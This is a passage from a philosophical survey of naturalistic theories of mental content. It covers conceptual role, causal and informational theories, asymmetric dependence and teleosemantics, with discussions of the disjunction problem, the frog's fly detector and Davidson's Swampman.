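Fodor and Lepore also ask what makes the two factors match. If they are independent, why couldn't a sentence have the role of "water is greenish" but be true if and only if 3 is a prime number? Someone who believed it would expect a greenish liquid, but their belief would be true because 3 is prime. Block replied in 1997, correctly, that anyone who accepts roles and truth conditions faces this question, whether or not they think both are factors of meaning, but this reply doesn't answer it.

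Block had begun to give one in 1986, when he argued that a word's role determines how it refers, though not what it refers to. Saul Kripke imagined that Moses did none of the things the Bible describes, but was a travelling fig merchant who spread stories about himself. People tend to say that Moses would in that case have been a fig merchant, not that there would have been no Moses. Block concludes that we use a name for whoever is connected to it by the right causes, even if he doesn't fit our descriptions of him, and that this is a fact about the name's role. Similarly, if we use "water" for whatever liquid is connected in the right way to our use of the word, then no word with that role could refer to the number 3, but our surroundings determine whether it refers to H2O or XYZ.

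Block's answer assumes that what happens inside a thinker can determine how a word relates to the world. Chalmers (2021) explains in *Inferentialism, Australian-Style* that this is a problem because inference relates mental states to each other, whereas truth conditions relate the mind to the world. He adds that we can often swap the contents of several representations without affecting any inferences.

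For example, suppose the world contains only a purring cat called Felix and a dog called Rex. Anna believes that Felix is a cat, that Rex is a dog and that cats purr. Now reinterpret her words so that "Felix" refers to the dog, "Rex" refers to the cat, "cat" and "purrs" apply only to the dog, and "dog" applies only to the cat. All the sentences she accepts are still true, and all her good inferences are still good. So her inferences don't determine which animal she calls "Felix".

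Chalmers responds by restricting the theory. Perceptual states and a few simple concepts get their content in some other way, perhaps from their causes or biological functions, and inferences determine the content of the rest. Suppose a man looks at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago and correctly concludes that it is noon. Anna may be unable to define knowledge, but if we describe this case to her, she can judge that the man doesn't know the time. On Chalmers's view, her dispositions to make such judgments determine what her concept of knowledge applies to. This seems a promising account of complex concepts, but it relies on another theory to connect the simple ones with the world.

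A state's role in someone's thought also includes the mistakes they make. Kripke asks what distinguishes someone who says by mistake that 57 + 65 = 5 from someone who uses "+" for a strange function that gives 5 for those two numbers and otherwise agrees with addition. Their willingness to correct the answer may not distinguish them, because both might correct it, or fail to, in the same way. Some philosophers hope to describe an ideal role without errors, just as physicists leave friction out of the law of free fall. But physicists can say what friction is without mentioning the law, whereas we seem to need to know what someone means by "+" before we can say which of their answers are errors.

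### Ramsey's causes and effects

Conceptual-role theorists develop Ramsey's idea that what matters about a belief is its causes and effects, and they count its effects on other beliefs among them. Harman denies that content depends on a thought's intrinsic nature. Ramsey also anticipated Block's appeal to similarity, since he required two states that express the same attitude to share many of their causes and effects, but not necessarily all.

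But these theorists give up the connection Ramsey made between content and usefulness in the case of the chicken. The bird that is immune to the caterpillars' poison could have an inner state with the same short role as the chicken's, and so the same narrow content. On Ramsey's formula, though, only the chicken believes that the caterpillars are poisonous. Block could allow that the two states differ in wide content, but he would need a theory of reference to explain why.

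## Content as what causes a state

Anna's inferences don't settle whether "Felix" is her name for the cat or the dog, but it might help that the cat usually prompts the thoughts she expresses with that name. *Causal theories* hold that a state represents what causes it, or what it reliably varies with, under certain conditions. They differ mainly over what those conditions are.

Research on vision makes the idea attractive. Cummins (1989), in *Meaning and Mental Representation*, asks how we decide that some structure in a frog's visual system is a motion detector. Roughly, we notice that it fires when something moves in front of the frog, and it is hard to see what else could make it one. Causation can also settle what a picture represents when resemblance can't. A photograph of Judy looks just as much like her identical twin Trudy, but it is of Judy because she played the right part in causing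 it, even if it doesn't look much like her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, Dennis Stampe used this sort of case in 1977, in the paper that began the recent debate.

### A horse on a dark night

Let COW be the state that Anna is normally in when she sees a cow. We would like to say that COW represents cows. On the crudest causal theory, it represents cows if she is in it when, only when and because there is a cow in front of her. But one dark night she sees a horse, takes it for a cow and goes into COW. Since horses on dark nights also cause COW, a crude causal theorist has to say that COW represents either a cow or a horse on a dark night, and therefore that Anna is right.

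This is the *disjunction problem*, which Fodor made famous in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style* (1984). The paper that looked like a cat was another example. The theory also changes the content of Anna's accurate thoughts. On this theory, when she looks at a cow at noon, she thinks only that it is either a cow or a horse on a dark night.

Cummins argues in *Covariance II*, a chapter of the same book, that we can always find a reliable cause, even for a single mistake, by describing the case in enough detail. The same horse, at the same distance and in the same light, would set off COW every time. Some mistakes are also systematic, as when someone takes every shrew she meets for a mouse.

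The word "when" is also a problem. Most cows never cause COW in Anna, because she never meets them. If we ignore these cows, COW might represent only black-and-white cows, or only the ones in the next field. We could require that any cow *would* cause COW if it had a fair chance, but then we have to say what a fair chance is.

### Stampe's ideal conditions

Stampe proposed that a state represents what would cause it under ideal conditions. In his example, a tree normally adds one ring a year, so twelve rings in its stump represent an age of twelve. If a twelve-year-old tree failed to add a ring in a drought year, its stump has eleven rings and misrepresents its age. Similarly, COW represents what would set it off at close range, in daylight and in a sober observer. Horses wouldn't set it off under those conditions, so Anna made a mistake.

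Fodor doubts that we can say which conditions are ideal without already knowing what the state represents. The diameter of a coin in his pocket varies with the air temperature if his body temperature stays the same, and with his body temperature if the air temperature stays the same. We could treat a steady body temperature as ideal and say that the coin represents the air temperature, or do the reverse, and nothing about the coin favours either choice. The choice is easy for a thermometer only because somebody made it to measure the air temperature.

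Good light and a short distance are not the ideal conditions for identifying everything. Telling diamonds from good fakes, for example, takes a jeweller's instruments. *Causal Theories of Mental Content* (California State University, Long Beach) points out that we have to rely on what a state represents to specify its ideal conditions, so using those conditions to explain what it represents is circular.

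Fodor adds that even if we could specify the normal conditions, a state might not represent the same thing outside them. Suppose insects bore into a tree and leave marks that pass for a ring. Under normal conditions the rings would have represented the tree's age, but now they might represent its age together with the insects' work. Similarly, COW might mean "cow" by day and "cow or horse" by night.

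In 1984 Fodor thought that functions could close this gap, and Stampe had appealed to them too. If a mechanism has the function of producing COW in response to cows, then COW means "cow" even when something goes wrong. But on this view a mechanism that works normally, in normal circumstances, can't produce a false belief. Fodor accepted that consequence to get a workable theory, but it seems implausible. Someone who mistakes a convincing model for a cow in daylight may have nothing wrong with her eyes or brain. If we call a field with a model cow in it abnormal, "normal" may end up meaning "free of error".

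### Dretske's information

Stampe's colleague Fred Dretske started from information instead. According to *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), a signal carries the information that something is a cow if it raises the probability that the thing is a cow to 1. Suppose Anna looks at 100 large shapes in the fields, of which 50 are cows, 30 are horses and 20 are bushes. Before she looks at a shape, the probability that it is a cow is 0.5.

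| | Cows that set off COW | Horses that set off COW | Bushes that set off COW | Probability of a cow, given COW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 50 of 50 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 20 | 50/50 = 1 |
| Dusk | 50 of 50 | 10 of 30 | 0 of 20 | 50/60 ≈ 0.83 |

In daylight COW carries the information that the shape is a cow. At dusk, even when the shape is a cow, COW carries only the information that it is a cow or a horse, since the probability that it is one or the other is 60/60. Dretske also requires these connections to hold by law, so COW doesn't carry the information that the shape is a cow just because Anna was lucky and made no mistakes.

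In daylight, COW also raises to 1 the probability that the shape is an animal. Dretske avoids concluding that COW means "animal" by identifying a state's content with the most specific information it carries. The information that something is a cow is more specific because it includes the information that it is an animal, and not the reverse.

Information can't be false, because if the probability of a cow is 1, there is a cow. To make room for error, Dretske separated the period when someone learns a concept from her later use of it. A teacher shows Anna cows in good conditions until her concept COW responds only to cows. This training fixes the concept's content, so if a horse triggers it after the lessons end, she has a false belief.

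Fodor calls this move "ingenious but hopeless". People don't stop learning a concept at any definite moment, and the account doesn't cover innate states, such as a newly hatched chick's aversion to certain caterpillars. His main objection is that the lessons connected COW with horses at dusk as well as with cows. A horse at dusk sets off COW in Anna now, so it would presumably have done so during the lessons if her teacher had shown her one. The account therefore still implies that COW means *cow or horse at dusk*.

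Dretske might reply that only the animals Anna actually saw matter, but this would conflict with the view he had taken of a variant of Twin Earth. In that case, a planet has both H2O and XYZ, and someone there learns the concept of water only from samples of XYZ. Dretske holds that her concept covers both liquids, because H2O would have had the same effect on her. A better reply is that the teacher would have corrected Anna if she had called the horse a cow. Fodor objects that this makes the content of COW depend on what the teacher intends to teach, and an intention already has content. Dretske later tried to do without the teacher by appealing to functions that states acquire through learning.

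Robert Rupert's "best test" theory (1999) would use the same table to compare how likely each kind of thing is to set off COW, rather than how likely a cow is once COW has occurred. At dusk all the cows set it off and only a third of the horses do, so COW means "cow". "Cow or horse" isn't a candidate, because Rupert considers only natural kinds. The theory allows for error without a learning period or ideal conditions, and it depends only on what Anna has actually met. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry describes a problem case. A child who has seldom seen a pig, and doesn't always recognise one, may think of pigs whenever someone asks which animal goes "oink". The question would then set off her concept of a pig more reliably than pigs do, so on Rupert's theory the concept would mean the question.

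### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

In *Psychosemantics* (1987) Fodor proposed a solution of his own, which compares the connections between COW and its various causes:

1. It is a law that cows cause COW.
2. Other things cause COW too, such as horses on dark nights.
3. Horses cause COW only because cows do. If cows didn't, horses wouldn't either.
4. Cows don't cause COW because horses do. If Anna learned to recognise horses in the dark, cows would still cause COW.

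The dependence is *asymmetric*, since horses cause COW only because cows do, while cows would still cause COW if horses didn't. On Fodor's theory, this is why COW means "cow" and why Anna was wrong about the horse. If COW meant "cow or horse", neither connection would depend on the other. The theory also covers cases where something other than a cow causes COW without Anna making a mistake. She may go into COW when someone asks her which animal gives milk, but the question has this effect only because cows cause COW.

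Fodor adds that the dependence must hold at the time, not just in the thinker's past. Pavlov trained a dog to salivate at the sound of a bell, and the training worked only because food already made the dog salivate. Without the added condition, the dog's salivation would mean "food".

Cummins's main objection is to steps 3 and 4. Horses on dark nights cause COW because they look like cows, or have the "cow look". There are three ways to break the connections.

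| Change | Do cows still cause COW? | Do horses still cause COW? |
|---|---|---|
| The cow look stops causing COW | no | no |
| Horses lose the cow look, because Anna learns to recognise them | yes | no |
| Cows lose the cow look, because a disease disfigures them | no | yes |

Step 3 is true if we imagine the change in the first row, but false if we imagine the one in the third. Step 4 is true for the change in the second row, but false for the one in the first. So no single rule for choosing the change makes both steps true. Fodor could stipulate which change goes with which step. Cummins admits he has no decisive answer to this, but doubts that such a contrived definition explains why COW means "cow". His complaint seems fair, because the only obvious reason to match changes to steps this way is that it gives the right content.

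Critics have also asked why horses should cause a state of Anna's brain *only because* cows do. One answer is that COW means "cow" and Anna mistakes horses for cows, but this uses the content to explain the dependence. Fodor can say instead that horses look like cows in the dark, which doesn't mention content. Such an answer is harder to give when the question about milk makes Anna think of cows, presumably because she understands the question.

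A surgeon could set off COW with an electrode, and this wouldn't depend on cows. Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa conclude that hardly any brain state would satisfy Fodor's conditions. Fodor can reply that he offers only a sufficient condition for content, so the electrode doesn't refute him. But *Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* argues that we must ask whether the dependence holds in actual cases, not just in hypothetical thinkers who satisfy the conditions. I think this is right, since a condition that Anna's states don't satisfy can't explain what her thoughts are about.

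The theory also has trouble with things that nobody can tell apart. Before chemists could distinguish jadeite from nephrite, people called both minerals "jade". Anything that stopped one from causing JADE would have stopped the other, so neither connection depended asymmetrically on the other, and the theory implies that JADE meant neither mineral. On Jesse Prinz's view, which Artiga (2012) discusses, a concept's content depends on both lawful covariation and what first caused the thinker to form the concept. JADE could then mean "jadeite" for someone who formed it from jadeite and "nephrite" for a neighbour who formed it from nephrite.

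### The cow, the light and the retinal image

Light travels from a cow to Anna's eye, forms an image on her retina and starts a signal in her optic nerve. All of these help to cause COW, so a causal theorist has to explain why COW represents the cow and not the light or the image. The same problem arises with Ryder's fuel gauge and the current in its wire. Appealing to ideal conditions doesn't solve this problem, since in good light there is both a cow and an image. Appealing to a learning period doesn't solve it either, because images of cows reached Anna's eyes throughout her lessons.

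Asymmetric dependence makes the problem worse. Suppose for simplicity that cows always produce one kind of retinal image. If this image stopped causing COW, cows would stop causing COW too. But if cows changed their appearance, the image would still cause COW whenever it occurred. So the connection with cows depends on the connection with the image, and not the reverse, which means that by Fodor's conditions COW means the image.

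Cows produce many different images, as well as sounds and smells. If one image stopped causing COW, cows could still cause COW in other ways, so COW doesn't mean that image. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry argues that the images don't depend on the cows either, since each image would still cause COW if cows changed their appearance. There is then no cause on which all the others depend, so COW has no content.

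Dretske made better use of this variety in a 1986 paper, "Misrepresentation". Suppose that of the 50 times Anna goes into COW in daylight, she sees the cow 40 times and only hears it the other 10. Given COW, the probability of a cow is 1, but that of a cow-like image is only 0.8. So COW carries information about the cow and not about the image. One could object that it also carries the information that there is either an image or a sound. Dretske answers that an animal able to learn can always acquire new signs. Anna may come to recognise cows by their bells, and then the list of images and sounds has to grow, while COW remains connected to the cow.

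Cummins regards this as progress, although it doesn't help with the horse. It assumes that the content of COW stays the same while Anna learns. An opponent could say that COW always means the current list, so its content changed when she learned about the bells.

### What causes leave out

Causal theories work best for perception. To find out what cells in the visual cortex represent, the neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded the cells' activity and looked for the features of the visual field that each cell responded to most strongly. A causal theory explains why this method is sensible.

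These theories also avoid the holism that is a problem for theories of conceptual role. Fodor points out that Aristotle thought about the same stars as we do, though he believed they were close to the earth and moved on glassy spheres. Likewise, Anna and her brother can share a belief about beer even if only she knows it attracts slugs.

Other concepts are harder for a causal theory to explain. The addition function doesn't cause anything, so it can't cause anyone's use of "+". Unicorns don't exist, so they can't cause UNICORN. Fodor could appeal to a law about what unicorns would cause if there were any, or say that the concept combines HORSE and HORN. But no such law would cover Vulcan, a planet astronomers once believed in, because laws connect properties, not individuals. Most causal theorists therefore offer only a sufficient condition for content and leave some concepts to another theory,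 perhaps one of conceptual role.

Even concepts of things that do exist may depend on other concepts. Physicists can detect protons only because they know a great deal of physics. Cummins objects that the reliable connection between protons and PROTON then depends on states that already have content, so the connection can't explain what content is. Fodor replies that only the connection matters, however it comes about, and that we can specify it without mentioning content. Cummins compares this to telling someone that caloric, the supposed substance of heat, is whatever increases in a pan of water on a lighted stove, which would identify caloric without explaining it. The objection has much less force against the frog's motion detector, which can respond to motion without a theory of it.

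These theories leave out what an organism does with a state, unless they add an appeal to functions. Sunburn varies with exposure to ultraviolet light but, as Cummins notes, doesn't represent it. A motion detector that had no effect on the rest of the frog would still vary with motion, though the frog couldn't use it to catch a fly. In Ramsey's chicken example, the caterpillar's appearance triggers the chicken's state, not the poison inside the caterpillar. If we consider only the trigger, the state seems to represent the appearance, whereas Ramsey's formula makes it about poison.

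## Content as biological function

*Teleosemantics* is a family of theories that explain content by usefulness, as Ramsey's formula does for the chicken. They derive a state's content from *proper functions*, the effects that led selection to preserve a trait or mechanism. Suppose chickens hatch with an aversion to certain caterpillars because this aversion kept their ancestors from eating poison. The aversion then has the function of keeping chickens away from poison, and may represent poison for that reason. A trait can have a function and fail to perform it, which gives these theories a way to explain error.

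### What a trait is for

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. In the 1970s Larry Wright tried to say why. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents his formula, the function of X is Z if and only if:

1. Z is a result of X's being there.
2. X is there because it does Z.

Thumping meets the first condition but not the second, since animals don't have hearts because hearts thump.

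The formula has trouble with malfunction. The pineal gland normally secretes the hormone melatonin. If Joe's gland is so damaged that it secretes none, melatonin isn't a result of the gland's being there. By condition 1, secreting melatonin is then not its function, so the gland isn't malfunctioning. Condition 2 is also too easy to meet. Suppose a man grips an electrified pole, and the current running through him stops him from letting go. The current results from his grip, and the grip continues because of the current, so the formula implies that the grip has the function of letting electricity through him. Wright conceded this and now requires the result to be beneficial.

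Karen Neander's 1991 definition drops condition 1 and replaces condition 2 with natural selection. Roughly, a trait's proper function is to do whatever traits of its type did that made the organism's ancestors fitter and so caused selection to favour the genes behind the trait. Joe's gland has the function of secreting melatonin because secreting it helped his ancestors. His own gland can be defective because its function doesn't depend on what it does or can do. Functional roles of the kind Block describes don't allow for defects if they consist of a part's actual dispositions, because a part that loses the disposition also loses the role.

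Neander's definition mentions traits "of X's type", so it would be circular if we sorted traits into types by their functions. Neander and Alex Rosenberg answer that we can first trace a line of inheritance and then divide it wherever selection for some effect starts or stops. A penguin's flippers descend from wings that selection favoured for flying, but they belong to a later stretch of the line, so flying isn't their function.

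Most human concepts are too recent for natural selection to have favoured them individually. Teleosemanticists therefore usually count learning, and sometimes cultural transmission, as further kinds of selection. Ruth Millikan adds that a new item can derive a function from the mechanism that produces it. For example, when an octopus settles on an unfamiliar kind of seabed, its camouflage mechanism may produce a pattern that neither it nor any ancestor has displayed before. That pattern still has the function of hiding the octopus there.

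### The frog

To derive contents from functions, teleosemanticists need to say whose function matters and how it determines a truth condition. They usually compare their answers using the example of a frog. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and his colleagues reported that a frog will starve among dead flies, because it doesn't react to food that isn't moving, but will leap at almost any small object that moves like an insect. They also recorded from nerve fibres in the frog's visual system that respond to such objects.

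A certain state of the frog's visual system makes it shoot out its tongue. That state might represent a fly, food, or just a small, dark, moving thing. If an experimenter flicks an inedible pellet past the frog and it snaps, it has made a mistake if the state represents a fly or food, but not if it represents a small, dark, moving thing.

### Millikan's consumers

Millikan, whose theory dates from 1984, treats every representation as a message from a producer to a consumer. Selection or learning has adapted the two to work together. For example, a beaver that slaps its tail on the water when it notices danger is a producer, and the other beavers, which dive in response, are consumers. In the frog, the visual system produces R, and the system that controls the tongue consumes it.

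As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains her method, we find R's content in three steps:

1. We identify the consumer's function, which is to feed the frog.
2. We look at the past occasions on which ancestral systems of this kind performed the function and so helped to preserve such systems.
3. We ask what R had to correspond to on those occasions to explain how the system succeeded.

The frogs got fed when there was food where they snapped, so R means that there is frog food at that place and time. Light from the prey and images on the retina don't feed a frog, so Millikan has an answer to the question of why R represents something in the pond rather than something in the eye. (She also requires a whole range of possible messages to correspond systematically to a range of conditions, as splashes at different places do to dangers at different places.)

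On Millikan's theory, a signal can have content even if its consumer rarely succeeds. Suppose a predator is near only 5 of every 100 times a beaver slaps its tail. Diving uses 1 unit of a beaver's energy, and escaping a predator is worth 100 units. Over 100 splashes, a beaver that always dives gains 5 × 100 − 100 × 1 = 400 units over one that ignores them, so selection will favour diving. The probability of danger, given a splash, is only 0.05, so on Dretske's account of information the splash doesn't carry the information that there is danger. On Millikan's theory it still means danger, because danger explains why diving was worthwhile on the few occasions when a predator was near.

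Millikan's theory agrees with Ramsey's formula that the chicken's aversion is about poison. But Ramsey considers what is useful to the bird now, while Millikan considers what was useful in the past. So a chicken that inherits the aversion but is immune to the poison has a belief about poison on Millikan's theory, but not on Ramsey's formula. Her theory may also help to decide whether the belief's content is "poisonous" or "contains the toxin". If the chicken's ancestors avoided caterpillars with several different toxins, only the fact that the caterpillars were poisonous explains all their successes. If there was only ever one toxin, the choice remains open.

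Obstacles are a problem for this theory, as they are for success semantics. An infected fly may kill a frog, and a frog that stops to eat near a crow may not live to benefit from the meal. Neander objects that, on Millikan's theory, R should mean something like "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan replies that the visual system could have the function of representing such a complicated condition only if something that reached the eye carried information about it, and nothing does. This reply is hard to assess because, if most flies are healthy, a small dark speck is good evidence of healthy food as well as of food. Millikan has to explain why only the information about food counts.

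Paul Pietroski's 1992 story of the kimu makes the theory's results look stranger. Kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state, B, that occurs in response to red. These kimu enjoy the state, so every morning they climb a hill to see the red sunrise. The climb happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only for this reason. On Millikan's theory, B means that there are no snorf about, although a kimu may never have seen a snorf and would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. Pietroski thinks it obvious that B represents red. Millikan accepts the result and asks how a tortoise could otherwise represent something as food, given that nobody can see nutritional value.

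### Papineau's desires

David Papineau developed a similar theory at about the same time, but he starts with desires. He holds that a desire's content is the effect it has the biological purpose of producing, meaning that some process of selection favoured the desire because it produced that effect. He then derives the truth conditions of beliefs from the contents of desires, much as Whyte does.

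Suppose Anna is hungry and goes to the fridge. Her desire is for food because selection favoured desires of this kind for leading her ancestors to get food. The belief on which she acts is then true if there is food in the fridge. This gives Ramsey's formula a biological basis, because Papineau can specify what the desire is for without mentioning what Anna believes. If the theory works, it avoids the circularity of explaining the contents of beliefs and desires in terms of each other.

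It may also handle the case of Anna, who can't tell alcohol-free beer from the real thing, better than Whyte's own account of desire does. Her taste for beer is learned, so its content is whatever rewarded her when she acquired it. The substitute gives her what she wants if that was the flavour, but not if it was the alcohol, even if she never finds out.

But Papineau has the same problem as Whyte, because a single desire has many effects. Selection favoured Anna's desire for food because it led to swallowing, absorbing nutrients and having descendants, and she presumably doesn't want all of these. In 1998 Papineau proposed that only a desire's *specific function* counts towards its content. If we divide an organism into parts according to what each does, the specific function of a part is its immediate effect at the lowest level of description where it still appears as a single part. This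 excludes absorbing nutrients, which is the digestive system's function, but whether it leaves exactly one effect is disputed.

Some desires don't seem to have a suitable history. John wants to bury his broken phone under a magnolia tree, which nobody has wanted before. People also want sunny weather, though the desire can't bring it about, and some want to kill themselves. Papineau can reply that once the basic beliefs and desires have content, so do the concepts in them, and people can combine these concepts into new desires. He would then have to explain why John's desire gets its content from its parts while Anna's gets it as a whole.

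For a long time Papineau doubted that this approach gave determinate content to the states of creatures without separate beliefs and desires, which may include frogs. His *Teleosemantics* (2016) offers a more general account, in which beliefs and desires are a special case. Like Millikan, he makes content depend on how a consumer behaves in response to a representation. The content is the condition that ensures this behaviour fulfils the whole system's specific function. If that function is to get food into the frog, R represents food.

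### Dretske's learned functions

In his later work Fred Dretske kept the idea that a state can carry information, or "indicate" something, and added that it represents what it has the *function* of indicating. States acquire such functions when learning connects them to behaviour. Ramsey's chicken is a good illustration:

1. At first the sight of a striped caterpillar puts the chicken into a certain state. In this farmyard all the striped caterpillars are poisonous, so the state indicates poison, but the chicken does nothing special about it.
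2. The chicken eats some of the caterpillars and falls ill.
3. It learns to refuse them. The state now causes the refusal, and it does so because it indicated poison.

From then on, the state has the function of indicating poison. If a harmless striped caterpillar arrives from the next farm, the state still occurs and misrepresents the caterpillar as poisonous.

This explanation works only if every striped caterpillar in the farmyard is poisonous. For Dretske, a state indicates poison only if the probability of poison, given the state, is 1. If 2 of the 20 striped caterpillars are harmless, the probability is 0.9, so the state never indicated poison and learning can't have recruited it *because* it did. But the chicken would surely still learn to refuse the caterpillars. Dretske says that indication requires a probability of 1 only under certain background conditions, but it is hard to specify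 these without simply excluding the harmless caterpillars. Millikan's account doesn't have this problem, as the beaver example shows.

Dretske's own test case, from 1986, is a bacterium that lives in the sea and dies in oxygen-rich water. Tiny magnets inside it pull it towards magnetic north, which in its home waters leads down to the oxygen-free sediment. If someone holds a bar magnet above it, it swims up and dies. This looks like a mistake if the magnets' function is to indicate where there is no oxygen. But one could equally well say their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, which they did correctly. Dretske concluded that such a simple creature doesn't provide a clear case of error. He thought a creature's states have determinate content only if it can keep learning new signs of the same thing, as Anna could learn to recognise cows by their bells. Barry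 Loewer objected that learning stops at death, so even Anna's list of signs is finite.

The frog's case is like the bacterium's. If R is innate and the frog can't learn other ways to detect food, Dretske's 1986 account gives no reason to say that R indicates food rather than small, dark, moving things. In 1988 he seems to have dropped the requirement that all determinate content depend on learning, but he still required learning for content that explains behaviour. So it is unclear how an innate state like R could represent anything beyond its immediate trigger.

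### Neander's response functions

Neander also returned to causes, but without requiring a probability of 1. She holds that sensory systems have *response functions*. If selection favoured a visual system partly because red things caused it to enter a certain state, RED, then the system has the function of producing RED in response to red, and RED represents red. Red things cause RED through intermediate links, such as the light they reflect. Selection favoured responding to the light as a means of responding to red things, not the reverse, so RED represents the colour of the thing rather than the light.

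A system can respond only to what affects it. A speck's nutritional value doesn't affect the frog's visual system, so selection can't have favoured the system for responding to it. Selection favoured a response to small, dark, moving things because these were nutritious often enough. On Neander's theory, R therefore means that there is something small, dark and moving. For the same reason, kimu represent red, and the chicken's visual state represents the caterpillar's stripes rather than its poison.

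The frog doesn't make a mistake when it snaps at a pellet, but Neander's theory still allows for error. Frogs with certain kinds of brain damage will try to catch an experimenter's hand, or their own legs. Their visual systems then produce R in response to something large, which isn't their function.

Neander's account applies only to perception. It explains content partly by causes, and tomorrow can't cause a thought about tomorrow, so concepts like this need another theory. Causes may not be enough even within perception. Todd Ganson points out that we judge distance partly by visual cues that correlate with distance but aren't caused by it, and he argues that Neander can't explain how we represent distance from such cues.

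| Theory | What R represents | Is the frog wrong about the pellet? |
|---|---|---|
| Millikan | frog food | yes |
| Papineau (1998) | nothing determinate, if frogs lack beliefs and desires | no definite answer |
| Papineau (2016) | probably food | yes |
| Dretske (1986) | nothing determinate, unless the frog can learn new signs of food | no definite answer |
| Neander | a small, dark, moving thing | no |

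### Is there a fact about what the frog sees?

None of the four concludes that R represents a fly, though people usually describe it that way. Jerry Fodor thought that functions couldn't settle what R represents. Suppose that all the flies in the frog's pond are small, dark, moving things, and that all the small, dark, moving things there are flies. Snapping at one is then useful whenever snapping at the other is, so we can describe R's function either way. If R's content depends on which description we choose, it isn't a natural fact about the frog.

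The standard reply is that selection depends on causes. Hearts always thump when they pump, but only the pumping helped animals to survive, so selection favoured hearts *for* pumping. Similarly, two properties can always occur together in a pond while only one of them helps to explain why frogs survived. Fodor later turned to properties that cannot occur separately, such as having three sides and having three angles. Teleosemanticists can answer that two properties with no causal difference between them are really one property that we think of in two ways. This is a fair reply for theories that aim to explain only reference and truth conditions.

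Neander raised a harder problem that arises even if the properties don't always occur together. In her example, selection favours a change in the haemoglobin of some antelopes. The change increases the oxygen they take up, which lets them graze on richer pasture on higher ground, so they are healthier and have more young. Each of these effects helps to cause the selection. In the same way, selection favoured the frog's mechanism because it responded to small, dark, moving things, because this helped the frog to catch them, and because they fed it. Every step was a cause, so the difference between causes and mere accompaniments doesn't single one out.

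Millikan and Neander each add a rule that picks out one step, though not the same one. Functional indeterminacy therefore need not refute either theory. Martínez argues in *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy* that Millikan's rule doesn't fully work. He proposes that R represents whatever kind of thing explains why being small, dark and moving so often goes with being nutritious. R is then about flies, or something close to flies. Artiga's *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* combines this proposal with Millikan's theory. Nicholas Agar includes all the properties that mattered, so that R means "small, dark, moving food".

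Schulte, in *How Frogs See the World* (2012), suggests choosing between candidate contents by asking which fit the science of vision, rather than by intuition. Vision scientists generally hold that the visual system first represents the surface features of things, and represents deeper properties, such as being edible, only on that basis. This favours Neander's theory over Millikan's, on which R represents food even though nothing in the frog represents a small dark speck. Carolyn Price, on the other side, argues that contents should make sense of behaviour, and that avoiding snorf is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing red. But a desire to see red makes better sense of a kimu that walks into a crowd of snorf to reach a red flag.

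We could also accept that there is no fact of the matter. Bergman, in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?* (2021), compares the frog's case to vagueness. There is no exact number of hairs below which a man is bald, yet "bald" is meaningful. This seems the most sensible view of the frog. Anna can believe that something is small, dark and moving and deny that it is food, so her states must distinguish the two. If the frog has only R and the snap that follows it, nothing it does depends on the distinction. The indeterminacy would be a serious problem only if it spread to Anna's beliefs, and a teleosemanticist still has to show that it doesn't.

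### Swampman

Donald Davidson described the best-known objection to teleosemantics in 1987. He raised it as a difficulty for his own theory, which also made content depend on the past. In his example, lightning strikes a swamp, destroys Davidson and, by coincidence, turns some of the swamp's matter into a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of him. The duplicate, Swampman, walks home, greets Davidson's friends and starts writing a philosophy paper, and nobody notices any difference. But he has no ancestors and has learned nothing, so his parts have no proper functions. Teleosemantics therefore implies that he has no beliefs or desires, and that nothing he thinks is true or false.

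Many people find this absurd. Ryder reports in *Teleosemantics and Swampman* that when he informally asked colleagues who want a naturalistic theory of content why they don't accept teleosemantics, Swampman was the most important reason. Externalists already accept that Swampman lacks some thoughts. He can't remember Davidson's wedding, because he wasn't there, and if he has never been in contact with water, it is unclear whether he can think about it. Teleosemantics goes much further and implies that he has no thoughts about anything.

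One answer is that we are misled by how well designed Swampman looks. Dretske imagined a storm in a junkyard that accidentally assembles a duplicate of his old Toyota Tercel, except that the needle of its "fuel gauge" doesn't move with the fuel. The gauge isn't broken, though we are tempted to say it is, because nobody made it to measure fuel. Dretske thought we should correct our intuitions about Swampman in the same way. The comparison is more convincing for functions than for minds. If consciousness depends only on the present state of the brain, Swampman has an experience of red when he looks at a sunset. It then presumably seems to him that something is red, which already sounds like a state with content. Dretske responded by denying that Swampman is conscious.

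Millikan and Neander compare Swampman's states to XYZ, which people from Earth would naturally but wrongly call "water". Similarly, we would naturally say that Swampman has beliefs, but we would be wrong if the hidden nature of belief is historical. The comparison shows that the intuition alone can't refute the theory. But it doesn't support the claim that the hidden nature of belief is its history rather than, say, the way it works in the brain, so that claim needs a separate argument.

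In *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying About Swampman* (2001), Papineau argues that teleosemantics is about what beliefs are in the actual world, so it doesn't matter if an imaginary creature could have beliefs without a history. He admits that real swampmen would threaten the theory if there were enough of them.

Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, argues that there have been real cases like Swampman's. Representation must have begun somewhere. A mutation might first have produced a state that occurs in the presence of some danger and makes the animal flee. The animal's offspring inherit the state and behave in the same way. On the teleosemantic account, the state represents danger in the offspring, because selection has now favoured it, but not in the parent, even though it saved the parent's life in the same way. A teleosemanticist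 can accept this, much as a ring becomes an heirloom only when someone inherits it, though the ring hasn't changed. But then the state's content doesn't seem to explain what the offspring do, since the parent's state caused the same behaviour without having that content.

*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (March 2026) grants that functions are natural facts that don't depend on anyone's interpretation. But it argues that teleosemantics explains what fixes content only within a system that already uses representations, so applying it to the origin of such systems assumes the kind of organisation we wanted to explain. Peters's example suggests a reply. The mutant's state was useful before it had any content, and selection needs only usefulness. So teleosemantics can explain when content began, although it leaves the origin of the useful mechanism to biology.

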